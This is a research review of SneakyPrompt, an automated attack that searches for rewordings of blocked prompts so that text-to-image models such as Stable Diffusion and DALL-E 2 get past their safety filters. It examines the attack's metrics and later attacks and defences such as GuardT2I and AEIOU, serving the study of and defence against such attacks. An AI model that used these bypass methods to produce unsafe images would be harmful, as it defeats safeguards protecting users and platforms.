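# How later research on text-to-image jailbreaks and defences has used and judged SneakyPrompt

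## What SneakyPrompt claimed and how it was tested

SneakyPrompt is an automated attack on the safety filters of text-to-image models, which are AI systems that generate pictures from written descriptions (prompts). Yuchen Yang, Bo Hui, Haolin Yuan and Yinzhi Cao of Johns Hopkins University and Neil Gong of Duke University described it in a preprint in May 2023, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, published the paper in 2024. When a filter blocks a prompt, the program searches for a rewording that gets past the filter and still produces much the same picture. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) called it the first automated framework for this task and released the code. Researchers have since compared new attacks with it and used it to test defences. The value of those comparisons depends on what the original experiments measured.

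### Image generators and their filters

A text-to-image model of this kind has two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives prompts with similar meanings similar numbers. Guided by the embedding, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, uses a public encoder from CLIP, a system that places texts and images in the same numerical space. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 also uses a CLIP encoder, but one that is not public.

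The encoder produces an embedding for any string, including strings that mean nothing to a human. So a prompt can contain no words from a banned list and still steer the model towards an unsafe image.

A safety filter is a component that blocks a prompt or a generated image judged unsafe. Yang and colleagues found no existing classification of such filters and drew up their own, with three kinds:

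- A text-based filter looks at the prompt, either for banned words, for closeness to banned words in the embedding space, or with a classifier trained to tell unsafe text from safe.
- An image-based filter runs a classifier on the finished picture.
- A text-image-based filter uses both. Stable Diffusion's own filter is of this kind: it compares the CLIP embedding of the picture with stored text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts, and blocks the picture if any of them is too close.

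Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered that last filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it is meant to block sexual content but does not check for violence.

These filters only stop the user from getting an unsafe picture; the model can still generate it. Concept erasure (also known as unlearning) instead changes the model's parameters so that it no longer generates a given concept. Yang and colleagues treated an erased model as one with a built-in filter and claimed, without testing it, that their attack would work there too.

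### What counts as an adversarial prompt

The paper's definition has two parts. Write $F(M,p)=1$ if the filter $F$ on model $M$ judges the picture from prompt $p$ to be sensitive, and $F(M,p)=0$ if it does not. Take a target prompt $p_t$ that the filter blocks, so that $F(M,p_t)=1$. A second prompt $p_a$ is adversarial relative to $p_t$ if

1. $F(M,p_a)=0$, meaning that it passes the filter, and
2. the picture $M(p_a)$ has similar visual semantics to $M(p_t)$.

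A rewording that passes the filter but produces an unrelated image, such as a teapot, fails the second condition, and Yang and colleagues explicitly do not count it.

SneakyPrompt searches for such prompts with reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program tries different options and learns to favour those that were rewarded. It penalises blocked prompts and rewards those that get through, with a larger reward the closer the picture is to the original meaning. This is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker sees only what the system returns, either a picture or a refusal. Because commercial services charge for each query, the number of queries is one of the paper's main measures.

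Yang and colleagues considered one-time attacks, in which the attacker searches for a new prompt against the live system, and re-use attacks, in which the attacker submits a prompt that worked before. They treated re-use as the default because it needs no further searching.

### The tests

Yang and colleagues used ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to write 200 unsafe target prompts and 100 harmless ones about dogs and cats. The harmless prompts let them demonstrate the attack on a filter that blocks pets, without showing readers anything unpleasant. They tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of six filters, and repeated the runs with an extra filter against non-English words. They also attacked DALL-E 2 through its public interface, with OpenAI's own filter in place.

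The table gives their main results. "Blocked unaltered" is the share of the target prompts that each filter caught before any attack.

| Filter | Works on | Parameters | Blocked unaltered | One-time bypass | Average queries | Re-use bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | text and image | 0 | 63% | 100.00% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Word list | text | 0 | 100% | 100.00% | 2.26 | 100.00% |
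| Text classifier | text | 66,955,010 | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100.00% |
| Image classifier | image | 2,299,203 | 75% | 100.00% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| CLIP image classifier | image | 215,618 | 82% | 100.00% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
| Dog-and-cat classifier | image | 2,230,170 | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
| DALL-E 2's own | unknown | unknown | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100.00% |

SneakyPrompt averages a one-time bypass rate of 96.37% and 14.68 queries per prompt across the six filters on Stable Diffusion. Against DALL-E 2, the bypass rate is 57.15%, with 24.49 queries per prompt.

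Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, the one most often available to later researchers, let through 37% of the unsafe prompts with no attack at all. Rando and colleagues found that this filter misses violent content, which may partly explain the figure, since the prompts covered violent as well as sexual scenes. Under SneakyPrompt's definition, the prompts that got through have no adversarial version, because the filter didn't block them.

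The results in the re-use column depend on the type of filter. A prompt that has passed a text filter once will keep passing until someone updates the filter, because the words stay the same. An image filter checks a new picture each time the prompt is used and catches some of them, which is why the bypass rate on Stable Diffusion's own filter fell from 100% to 69.35%. DALL-E 2's 100% on re-use is what one would expect from a text filter, though OpenAI's design is not public and Yang and colleagues simply called the result interesting.

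The result also held only while the service stayed the same. The photography news site PetaPixel, in *Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts* (2023), tried the published words on DALL-E that November and found that they no longer worked. This informal check could not establish whether the filter had been updated or the model had changed. Yang and colleagues had already reported their findings to OpenAI and to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. OpenAI did not respond, while Stability AI expressed interest in working with them on stronger filters.

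DALL-E 2's filter was the only commercial one in the study. The conference's reviewers listed this as their one noteworthy concern, saying the paper lacked evidence that SneakyPrompt works on closed filters more broadly. Yang and colleagues agreed that more tests would have strengthened the paper, but replied that many other services either had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much.

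### How close the pictures stayed

To check the second half of the definition, the paper relies mostly on the FID score, short for Fréchet inception distance. FID compares two sets of pictures. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and the score measures how far apart the two sets of features lie, using the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

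Yang and colleagues compared the attack's pictures with two reference sets: 1,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion drew from the 200 unsafe prompts with its filter off, and more than 40,000 real unsafe images. A lower score means the pictures are more alike. For comparison, they report that the unfiltered Stable Diffusion pictures score 113.20 against the real images, and pictures of cats and dogs score 299.06.

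On that scale, one-time attacks on Stable Diffusion's own filter did well, scoring 132.01 against the real images. The DALL-E 2 results were weaker, at 187.26 for one-time attacks and 243.25 for re-used prompts. The latter is about 70% of the way from the unsafe yardstick to the cats and dogs. Yang and colleagues wrote that a prompt which beats DALL-E 2's filter once will do so repeatedly "with NSFW images generated" (NSFW, "not safe for work", is their term for unsafe content). The 100% bypass rate for re-used prompts supports the claim that they keep beating the filter, but the claim about the images seems less certain, at least if it means pictures as faithful as the first one.

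These numbers need caution because FID responds to style as well as content and tends to run high on small sets of pictures. It also describes a whole set, so it cannot show whether a particular picture is unsafe. Style and sample size would not obviously explain the rise from 187.26 to 243.25 within the same model, though. Selection is a likelier explanation, because a one-time search keeps a picture that scored well for meaning, while re-use takes whatever the next batch of random noise produces. Stable Diffusion's own filter shows a similar but smaller rise, from 132.01 to 169.15.

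SneakyPrompt looks better on a separate measure. Yang and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each image matched the original unsafe wording. Images from the unaltered prompts averaged 0.298, and images from the adversarial prompts averaged between 0.267 and 0.291, depending on the filter. The paper reports these averages for five of the Stable Diffusion filters but not for DALL-E 2. The search uses a similarity score of this kind as its reward, so it partly selects for good results on this measure.

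### What the claim of superiority rests on

Yang and colleagues claimed that SneakyPrompt outperforms earlier methods. They mainly compared it with TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, three older attacks from language research that fool a text classifier by making small changes to a text, such as altering spellings or substituting synonyms. They also tried simpler versions of their own search, including one that picks replacement words at random. All the columns except the last refer to Stable Diffusion's own filter, and the FID scores are calculated against the unfiltered Stable Diffusion pictures.

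| Method | One-time bypass | Average queries | FID, one-time | Re-use bypass | One-time bypass, DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100.00% | 9.51 | 108.31 | 69.35% | 57.15% |
| Random search | 100.00% | 1,094.05 | 128.25 | 61.35% | no figure |
| TextFooler | 99.20% | 27.56 | 149.42 | 29.01% | 0.00% |
| TextBugger | 100.00% | 41.45 | 165.94 | 38.65% | 1.00% |
| BAE | 93.57% | 43.31 | 158.78 | 26.85% | 0.00% |

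SneakyPrompt's 100% bypass rate on Stable Diffusion was no advantage, since TextBugger also got 100% and the weakest of the older methods got 93.57%. But SneakyPrompt needed only about a third as many queries as TextFooler, produced images closer to the intended ones, and found prompts that kept working much more often.

The random search used no learning, yet its prompts still worked 61.35% of the time when re-used, far more often than those of any older method and only eight points below the full system. Most of the re-use advantage therefore seems to come from what the search is allowed to substitute and how it checks the result. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of queries, by a factor of roughly 115. That is a large practical gain when each query costs money, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds prompts other methods can't. Two other simple searches had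 lower bypass rates than random search, at 87.42% and 78.21%, though they used fewer queries.

The gap is wider on DALL-E 2 than anywhere in the Stable Diffusion comparison, with SneakyPrompt at 57.15% and the other methods at 0 or 1%. The paper's case for a new capability rests largely on this result. But Yang and colleagues report no random-search figure for DALL-E 2, so it is unclear how much of the 57.15% needed reinforcement learning. Some of the zeros also come from handwritten prompts, which they took from Rando and colleagues and from a study by Qu and colleagues. Both sets came out of research on open models such as Stable Diffusion, so their failure on DALL-E 2 is little evidence of what a patient human could have done against its filter.

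### Are larger filters safer?

The paper also claims that filters with more parameters are more robust to both one-time and re-use attacks "on all metrics", but its own results do not support this.

The text classifier supports the claim. At 67 million parameters it is by far the largest of the six filters, and it held the one-time bypass rate to 78.84%, the lowest on Stable Diffusion. The word list, which has no learned parameters, took only 2.26 queries to bypass. But the CLIP image classifier, the smallest learned filter at about 216,000 parameters, took 22.28 queries, while the ordinary image classifier, more than ten times its size, took 17.18. The text classifier took 19.65, and prompts that had bypassed it once worked every time they were re-used. Across the four learned filters, the rank correlation between size and queries is negative, at −0.4. Four data points are too few to establish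 that smaller filters are harder to bypass, but they are enough to rule out the claim that larger ones do better on "all metrics".

Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this in the next paragraph of the paper, where they note that the CLIP image classifier outperforms the ordinary one and attribute the difference to the richer information in CLIP's embeddings. They present this as a comparison between filters of similar size, but these two filters are not similar in size.

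The parameter counts are also odd. Stable Diffusion's own filter is listed with zero parameters, but it needs CLIP's image encoder to run, and that network is larger than the text classifier. The count for the CLIP image classifier likewise covers only the small classifier on top. If CLIP is counted, Stable Diffusion's own filter is one of the largest of the six, yet SneakyPrompt bypassed it in fewer than ten queries on average. A filter's input and training data seem at least as likely to matter as its size, and the experiment cannot separate their effects because it varied all three at once.

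### Two definitions of bypass rate

The two versions of the paper define the bypass rate differently. The preprint, *SNEAKYPROMPT* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), defines it as the number of adversarial prompts that pass the filter while preserving the unsafe meaning (or the cat or dog), divided by the total number of queries. The accepted version defines a one-time rate and a re-use rate, and neither definition mentions preserving meaning. The one-time rate is the number of adversarial prompts that pass, divided by the total number of adversarial prompts. The re-use rate is the share of re-uses that pass, counting only prompts that succeeded the first time.

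The headline figures are nevertheless identical in both versions, so at least one definition does not describe what the researchers counted. The preprint's denominator must be wrong, and the accepted version corrects it. If each success against Stable Diffusion's own filter took 9.51 queries, dividing by the number of queries would give a bypass rate of about 10.5%, but both versions report 100%.

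It is less clear whether a picture had to be unsafe for its prompt to count as a bypass. One result suggests that it did. Yang and colleagues reported a 0% bypass rate on Stable Diffusion for a rival method by Maus and colleagues, explaining that it could not generate any unsafe images in 5,000 queries. Harmless pictures would normally pass the filter, so the zero makes most sense if they did not count as successes. However, when SneakyPrompt's search runs out of queries, it returns its best prompt even if the picture never came close enough to the target, and under the accepted wording such a prompt would count as a bypass.

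The difference matters when comparing SneakyPrompt's 100% or 57.15% with later results. Many later studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an image judged unsafe. By that measure, a prompt that passes the filter but produces a harmless image counts as a failure.

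## How later attack studies compared themselves with SneakyPrompt

Later papers often list Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, two attacks from late 2023, alongside SneakyPrompt as baselines for new methods to beat. Neither paper includes SneakyPrompt in its main results, and only one of the two research groups ran it at all. The JailFuzzer and PromptTune papers, which present attacks that use language models to reword prompts, make more direct comparisons with SneakyPrompt.

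### Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, used a text encoder to find prompts that bring back a concept developers had tried to remove from a model. They took 95 nudity-related prompts from I2P, a public collection of problem prompts, and generated one picture for each. They counted an attempt as successful if NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, found any in the picture. On ESD, a version of Stable Diffusion with nudity erased, the original prompts succeeded 12.63% of the time and Ring-A-Bell's prompts 35.79%. The baseline in the main results, an earlier method called QF-Attack that adds a few characters to a prompt to change the picture, succeeded 6.32% of the time.

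Hsu and colleagues include SneakyPrompt only in an appendix. They ran its released code with the default settings and a limit of 60 queries. They tried it on ESD and on three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers each picture away from unsafe concepts during generation without changing the model's parameters.

| Protected model | Original prompts | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
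| ESD | 12.63% | 12.63% | 35.79% |
| SLD, medium | 30.53% | 27.37% | 91.58% |
| SLD, strong | 12.63% | 7.37% | 61.05% |
| SLD, maximum | 2.11% | 3.16% | 42.11% |

That works out to 48 unsafe pictures for SneakyPrompt across the four models and 55 for the unaltered prompts, so the attack achieved nothing. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to its search, which relies on a filter's refusals as the signal to continue. A model that has lost a concept rarely draws anything a filter would refuse, so the search accepts a harmless picture as a success and stops. The numbers fit this explanation, since a search that stops at once should score about the same as no attack. This also makes the experiment a poor test of how good the search is. The result still counts against Yang and colleagues' untested claim that SneakyPrompt would work on erased models, at least for the released code.

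In *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (a different Yang from SneakyPrompt's lead author) reword prompts to get past prompt filters and, in image editing, also alter the input picture to get past image filters. They tested 1,000 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated four pictures for each. Averaged over three image detectors, 83.37% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, compared with 61.27% for human-written prompts from I2P and about 37% for the best version of QF-Attack. The QF-Attack figure is recalculated from its three detector scores because the average printed in the paper, 29.10%, is too low.

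*MMA-Diffusion* came out in November 2023, six months after SneakyPrompt became public, but SneakyPrompt is not among its 42 references or mentioned in its supplement.

Later papers grouped SneakyPrompt and other attacks by different criteria. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents PromptTune, sorts attacks by what the attacker can access. It classes SneakyPrompt as a black-box attack, and Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion as "no-box" attacks, which use a stand-in text encoder and never access the target model. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024), which presents JailFuzzer, sorts attacks by how much of the prompt they change. SneakyPrompt changes a few words, while Ring-A-Bell changes the whole prompt. The paper leaves out MMA-Diffusion, which it classes as needing access to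 the model's internals.

Convenience probably mattered too. Code has been released for MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, and each can take an unsafe prompt and return a reworded one, so a new study can run all three on the same list of prompts. They were built for different settings, though. MMA-Diffusion's rewording assumes a list of banned words, Ring-A-Bell targets models with a concept removed, and SneakyPrompt needs a filter that blocks requests.

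### JailFuzzer

JailFuzzer uses language models to reword a prompt repeatedly, drawing on what worked before. Dong and colleagues kept close to the original SneakyPrompt experiment, using the same 200 unsafe prompts, the same kinds of filter and the same threshold for CLIP similarity between the picture and the original wording. Their open models were Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL and 3. A prompt counted as a success if it passed the filter and its picture met the similarity threshold, so no separate judge decided whether the picture was unsafe. JailFuzzer could use up to 54 queries per prompt. The paper's description of its baselines doesn't give a limit for SneakyPrompt, whose default is 60.

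Dong and colleagues report that JailFuzzer had the highest one-time bypass rate against every filter and a re-use rate comparable to SneakyPrompt's. It also needed far fewer queries than SneakyPrompt, except against the word-list filter, where the two needed about the same number. The paper shows SneakyPrompt's bypass rates and query counts only in charts, without exact numbers.

The set-ups are similar enough to compare JailFuzzer's scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with those Yang and colleagues published for SneakyPrompt. Both bypassed the model's own filter every time, JailFuzzer with 7.04 queries and SneakyPrompt with 9.51. JailFuzzer also bypassed the text classifier more often (88.30% against 78.84%), and its saving in queries was largest against the image classifiers. SneakyPrompt did better when prompts were re-used. Its prompts got past Stable Diffusion's own filter 69.35% of the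 time, against 50.45% for JailFuzzer's, and it was also ahead on all three image classifiers. Either "comparable" is a loose description, or SneakyPrompt did worse in Dong and colleagues' tests than in Yang and colleagues' tests.

JailFuzzer's low query count also depends on having many prompts to work through, because it reuses what it learned from earlier prompts, while SneakyPrompt starts each search afresh. When Dong and colleagues switched this memory off, JailFuzzer's bypass rate on Stable Diffusion's own filter fell from 100% to 81.65% and its query count rose to 12.11, both worse than SneakyPrompt's published figures. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that JailFuzzer performs less well for an attacker who wants one particular picture and has no stored experience.

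### PromptTune

PromptTune trains a language model to reword an unsafe prompt in one attempt. Three of its five authors (Yuchen Yang, Yinzhi Cao and Neil Gong) also wrote SneakyPrompt, so this is the only comparison in which the baseline's creators took part.

Jiang and colleagues tested on SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, with three sets of 100 sexual prompts. The filters were a word list, a text classifier and a CLIP-based image classifier. They ran SneakyPrompt alone, then again starting from prompts reworded by PromptTune. They say the search has a query limit but do not give the number.

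| Filter | Prompt set | Bypass, no attack | Bypass, SneakyPrompt | Bypass, combined | Queries, SneakyPrompt | Queries, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | NSFW-56k | 10% | 51% | 96% | 6.55 | 3.51 |
| Text classifier | Civitai | 15% | 46% | 96% | 5.63 | 3.60 |
| Text classifier | ShortPrompt | 13% | 88% | 98% | 10.5 | 2.28 |
| Image classifier | NSFW-56k | 18% | 97% | 100% | 9.84 | 3.03 |
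| Image classifier | Civitai | 53% | 100% | 100% | 4.52 | 1.49 |
| Image classifier | ShortPrompt | 37% | 100% | 99% | 8.73 | 1.15 |

Both versions got past the word list every time. The bypass rate covers all 100 prompts in a set, including those the filter would have let through anyway. The image classifier would have let through more than half of the Civitai prompts, which may be why SneakyPrompt needed so few queries there.

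The combination helped most against the text classifier. A common criticism of SneakyPrompt, made by both Dong and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, is that it works by replacing individual sensitive words. Such a method should struggle when the unsafe meaning is spread over a long description. Against the text classifier, SneakyPrompt scored 88% on ShortPrompt but only about half on two other sets, whose prompts are on average about four times as long. The sets also differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

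Jiang and colleagues describe the quality of the combined attack's pictures as comparable, but the FID scores, measured against an unfiltered model's pictures, got worse in 8 of 15 comparisons. For the Civitai prompts with the image classifier, the score rose from 128 to 222, a large loss of similarity. The combined attack seems to have saved some queries by producing less faithful pictures.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two altered models, MACE and SafeGen, which suppress unsafe content. These models never refuse a prompt, so a bypass rate would be meaningless. The study instead reported the average CLIP similarity between each picture and the original unsafe wording. SneakyPrompt scored between 0.268 and 0.285, and the combination between 0.275 and 0.295. This measure favours SneakyPrompt, whose search rewards the same kind of similarity. Detectors of unsafe images would have been a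 better test. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), the preprint of the same title, used none. The 2026 version adds three, but only for PromptTune and the no-box attacks, so it doesn't show how often SneakyPrompt's pictures were unsafe.

Both papers also criticise SneakyPrompt for needing many queries. In Jiang and colleagues' tests it averaged between 2 and 18, and starting from PromptTune's rewording saved about 4.7 queries per prompt across all 15 comparisons. However, training PromptTune takes roughly 132,000 queries, because the training set had 66,000 prompts, each with two rewordings to try on the target model. At 4.7 queries saved per prompt, an attacker would break even after about 28,000 prompts. Jiang and colleagues list this initial requirement among their limitations and call it "non-trivial".

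### Are nonsense words easy to detect?

SneakyPrompt often replaces a sensitive word with something that makes no sense in the sentence. Dong and colleagues write that perplexity filters easily detect such prompts. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1,\dots,w_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

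where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. Fluent text scores low. With GPT-2 as the language model, prompts made against Stable Diffusion 1.4's own filter averaged 37.56 for JailFuzzer, 859.74 for SneakyPrompt and 9,181.73 for Ring-A-Bell.

That gap is wide enough that a filter could probably exploit it, but Dong and colleagues report testing such a filter only on JailFuzzer. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity among the 200 original prompts. JailFuzzer still bypassed the filter every time, though it needed 7.76 queries instead of 7.04. Without the same test on SneakyPrompt, the claim that these filters catch it easily rests on average perplexity, which a few very odd prompts can raise. A cut-off set by the highest-perplexity original prompt may also be quite lenient. A stricter one would risk blocking honest users, many of whom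 write prompts as strings of keywords.

Yang and colleagues had anticipated a simpler version of the objection. They added a filter that blocks any prompt containing a non-English word, then ran SneakyPrompt again with its search restricted to common English words. With this filter on top of Stable Diffusion's own, the one-time bypass rate stayed at 100%. The number of queries rose from 9.51 to 12.65, and the re-use rate fell from 69.35% to 65.51%. The images matched the intended ones about as closely as before.

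Results with the other filters were similar. The one-time bypass rate fell most on the text classifier, from 78.84% to 73.61%. Yang and colleagues put the average rise in queries at 3.11, but their table gives about 2.6. The extra filter did little against an attack that can work without invented words, but it cut the one-time rate of TextBugger, which relies partly on misspelling, from 100% to 36.38%.

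A test in the MMA-Diffusion supplement points to the same conclusion. Yang, Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 delete non-dictionary words and special characters from their adversarial prompts, and 87% of the cleaned prompts still produced unsafe pictures.

These results contradict the criticism that SneakyPrompt depends on made-up words. A perplexity filter might still stop it, because ordinary English words in a senseless order pass a dictionary check but have high perplexity. Jiang and colleagues found that garbled text can make a prompt more likely to be blocked, even by an ordinary text classifier. Between 10% and 15% of their unaltered prompts got past the classifier, compared with none of Ring-A-Bell's and at most 5% of MMA-Diffusion's. SneakyPrompt leaves most of the sentence intact, and at least 46% of its prompts got past.

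### Why the scores don't line up

An attack's bypass rate can be much higher than its attack success rate. In an invented example, a filter blocks 50 unsafe prompts, and an attack finds a rewording of each that gets through, so the bypass rate is 100%. A judge then looks at one picture per rewording and finds that 20 are unsafe, while the other 30 have lost the unsafe part. The attack success rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

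An attack's success rate rises if the attacker generates four pictures per prompt and counts a success when any of them is unsafe. If each picture independently had a 40% chance of success, the rate would rise from 40% to $1-0.6^4\approx 87\%$ with no change to the attack. Real gains are smaller because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. MMA-Diffusion's score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 67.54% with one picture to 83.37% with four.

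The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more. Hsu and colleagues scored P4D, another attack on erased models, with two versions of NudeNet, and its success rate on ESD was 21.05% under the stricter version and 66.31% under the more lenient one. SneakyPrompt's result on ESD shows that an attack can bypass a model without producing nudity. An erased model refuses nothing, so every prompt counts as a bypass, but only 12.63% of the pictures contained nudity.

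### How carefully researchers ran the baselines

Hsu and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt once, with default settings, but tried many variants of their own method, Ring-A-Bell, on the same 95 prompts they used for the main result. The variants scored from 11.58% to 35.79% on ESD, and the main table reports the highest score. The lowest is just below SneakyPrompt's 12.63%, so Ring-A-Bell's lead on ESD owes much to tuning. On SLD at maximum strength, even the weakest variant scored 21.05%, against 3.16% for SneakyPrompt, so tuning explains little of the lead there.

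Dong and colleagues treated SneakyPrompt well in one respect, using the prompts and threshold on which it was developed. Elsewhere they gave JailFuzzer help that SneakyPrompt did not get. To attack models that suppress unsafe content without refusing, they changed JailFuzzer's stopping rule so that it continued until a detector found something unsafe. JailFuzzer then bypassed three such defences 81% to 94% of the time. Hsu and colleagues attributed SneakyPrompt's failure against ESD to the lack of a rule like this. None of these papers reports running SneakyPrompt with the same change, though the change looks small.

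Yang, Gao and colleagues took more care with QF-Attack. They wrote that a fair comparison was "not straightforward", then gave QF-Attack the same goal as their own method and increased the effort for one version. SneakyPrompt had run TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE with default settings, on a task they were not designed for, and later studies largely treated SneakyPrompt the same way. Differences of a few points or a few queries in these comparisons therefore mean little, but gaps as wide as those on SLD are unlikely to come from tuning alone.

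## How filters and concept-erased models fared against SneakyPrompt

Researchers have tested defences against SneakyPrompt in two ways. In a replayed test, they submit adversarial prompts that SneakyPrompt found against another system. In an adaptive test, they run its search on the defended system, so the search can adapt to that system's responses. Replaying takes less computation and gives every defence the same input, but a low attack success rate shows only that the defence resists those particular prompts. An attacker facing a new defence would use SneakyPrompt to search for new prompts.

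A result labelled "SneakyPrompt" may not involve an attack. *DSS* (2026), which presents a concept-erasure method, describes two tests under that name. One generates two images from each of the 200 original unsafe prompts, unaltered. The other, which is the only adaptive test of the two, runs the official SneakyPrompt search separately against each defence.

### GuardT2I

GuardT2I is a prompt filter from some of the researchers behind MMA-Diffusion. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, rely on the fact that an adversarial prompt's embedding must still carry the unsafe meaning, however harmless the wording looks. The filter works in four steps:

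1. The image generator's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, as it would anyway.
2. A language model translates the embedding back into plain text. Its training data were 10 million image captions, safe and unsafe, with no adversarial prompts.
3. The filter looks for any of 25 listed sexual terms in the translation and blocks the prompt if it finds one.
4. Otherwise, a second model compares the translation with the original prompt. If the two are too different, the filter blocks the prompt.

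A harmless prompt comes back almost unchanged, while an adversarial one tends to come back much more explicit. The check takes about 0.06 seconds and runs during the roughly 18 seconds of image generation, so the user doesn't wait longer.

Yang, Gao and colleagues replayed published prompts from several attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report AUROC, the chance that a filter gives a random adversarial prompt a higher risk score than a random harmless one (50% is no better than guessing). The false-alarm columns give the share of harmless prompts blocked when the filter is strict enough to catch 95% of the adversarial ones.

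| Prompts | GuardT2I, AUROC | GuardT2I, false alarms | OpenAI Moderation, AUROC | OpenAI Moderation, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.86% | 6.50% | 98.50% | 4.40% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.86% | 6.59% | 73.02% | 40.20% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.91% | 0.35% | 99.35% | 0.70% |
| P4D | 98.36% | 41.67% | 95.68% | 25.42% |
| I2P, sexual | 93.05% | 25.50% | 91.93% | 35.50% |
| I2P, all | 92.56% | 34.96% | 84.60% | 59.09% |

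OpenAI's general-purpose text filter did slightly better than GuardT2I on SneakyPrompt's prompts, but GuardT2I remains effective against more kinds of attack, especially MMA-Diffusion. GuardT2I's false-alarm rate averages 19.26% over the six sets, which would be hard for a public service to accept. Its 6.50% rate for SneakyPrompt alone slightly understates the false alarms to expect in use, because an operator has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack is coming.

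With the threshold set to block 5% of harmless prompts, SneakyPrompt's attack success rate was 9.89%. This rate and those for three other defences on the same prompts are all multiples of 1/91, so the test probably used 91 prompts, 9 of which succeeded. With so few prompts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The paper's text gives the average attack success rate against GuardT2I as 8.75%, but that is the rate for P4D, and the average in the results table is 11.68%.

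Yang, Gao and colleagues also tested the two checks separately. On SneakyPrompt's prompts, the word list scored 53.30%, hardly better than guessing, and the comparison of texts scored 97.39%. GuardT2I therefore catches these prompts almost entirely because their wording differs from what the embedding means. The paper reports a single figure for SneakyPrompt, so it is unclear whether the comparison works as well when SneakyPrompt's search uses only ordinary English words.

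The adaptive test of GuardT2I used a different attack, a version of MMA-Diffusion adjusted to fool both the filter and the image model. Its success rate reached 16%, or 24% with twice the computation, compared with 10.20% for replayed MMA-Diffusion prompts. There was a trade-off between passing the filter and producing unsafe pictures. The version that passed most often (71% of the time) produced an unsafe picture in only 12.67% of those cases. These results are good evidence that GuardT2I is hard to beat even for someone who knows how it works, but they also show that a replayed score, such as SneakyPrompt's 9.89%, can overstate a filter's strength.

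### AEIOU

The filter in *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for unsafe meaning at an earlier stage, in the text encoder's attention heads. These are small units that each pick out different information from the prompt before the encoder merges it all into an embedding. Wang and colleagues argue that merging mixes the unsafe signal with everything else in the prompt.

For head $h$ in layer $l$, they compute the average output for unsafe prompts, $\mu_m^{l,h}$, and for harmless ones, $\mu_b^{l,h}$. The direction that best separates the two groups is

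$$u^{l,h}=S_w^{-1}\left(\mu_m^{l,h}-\mu_b^{l,h}\right)$$

where $S_w$ measures how much the outputs vary within each group. If $c_p^{l,h}$ is the head's output for a new prompt $p$, the prompt's score is its average extent along these directions, over $L$ layers with $H$ heads each:

$$\mathrm{Score}(p)=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\langle c_p^{l,h},u^{l,h}\rangle}{\lVert u^{l,h}\rVert}$$

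The filter blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Filtering adds less than a millisecond on Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder.

Wang and colleagues first ran a replayed test, in which they generated prompts with SneakyPrompt's public code and gave the same prompts to AEIOU and eight other filters. The table shows the share of adversarial prompts that some of these filters caught and how often each blocked harmless captions.

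| Filter | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEIOU | 99.03% | 99.89% | 100.00% | 0.85% |
| AEIOU, trained without adversarial prompts | 98.06% | 99.11% | 100.00% | 0.87% |
| GuardT2I | 88.35% | 83.65% | 100.00% | 7.79% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.58% | 81.76% | 91.26% | 1.18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.11% | 70.30% | 61.17% | 0.10% |
| Latent Guard | 24.27% | 77.53% | 59.22% | 14.03% |
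| Aliyun Text Moderation | 0.00% | 15.02% | 54.37% | 0.23% |

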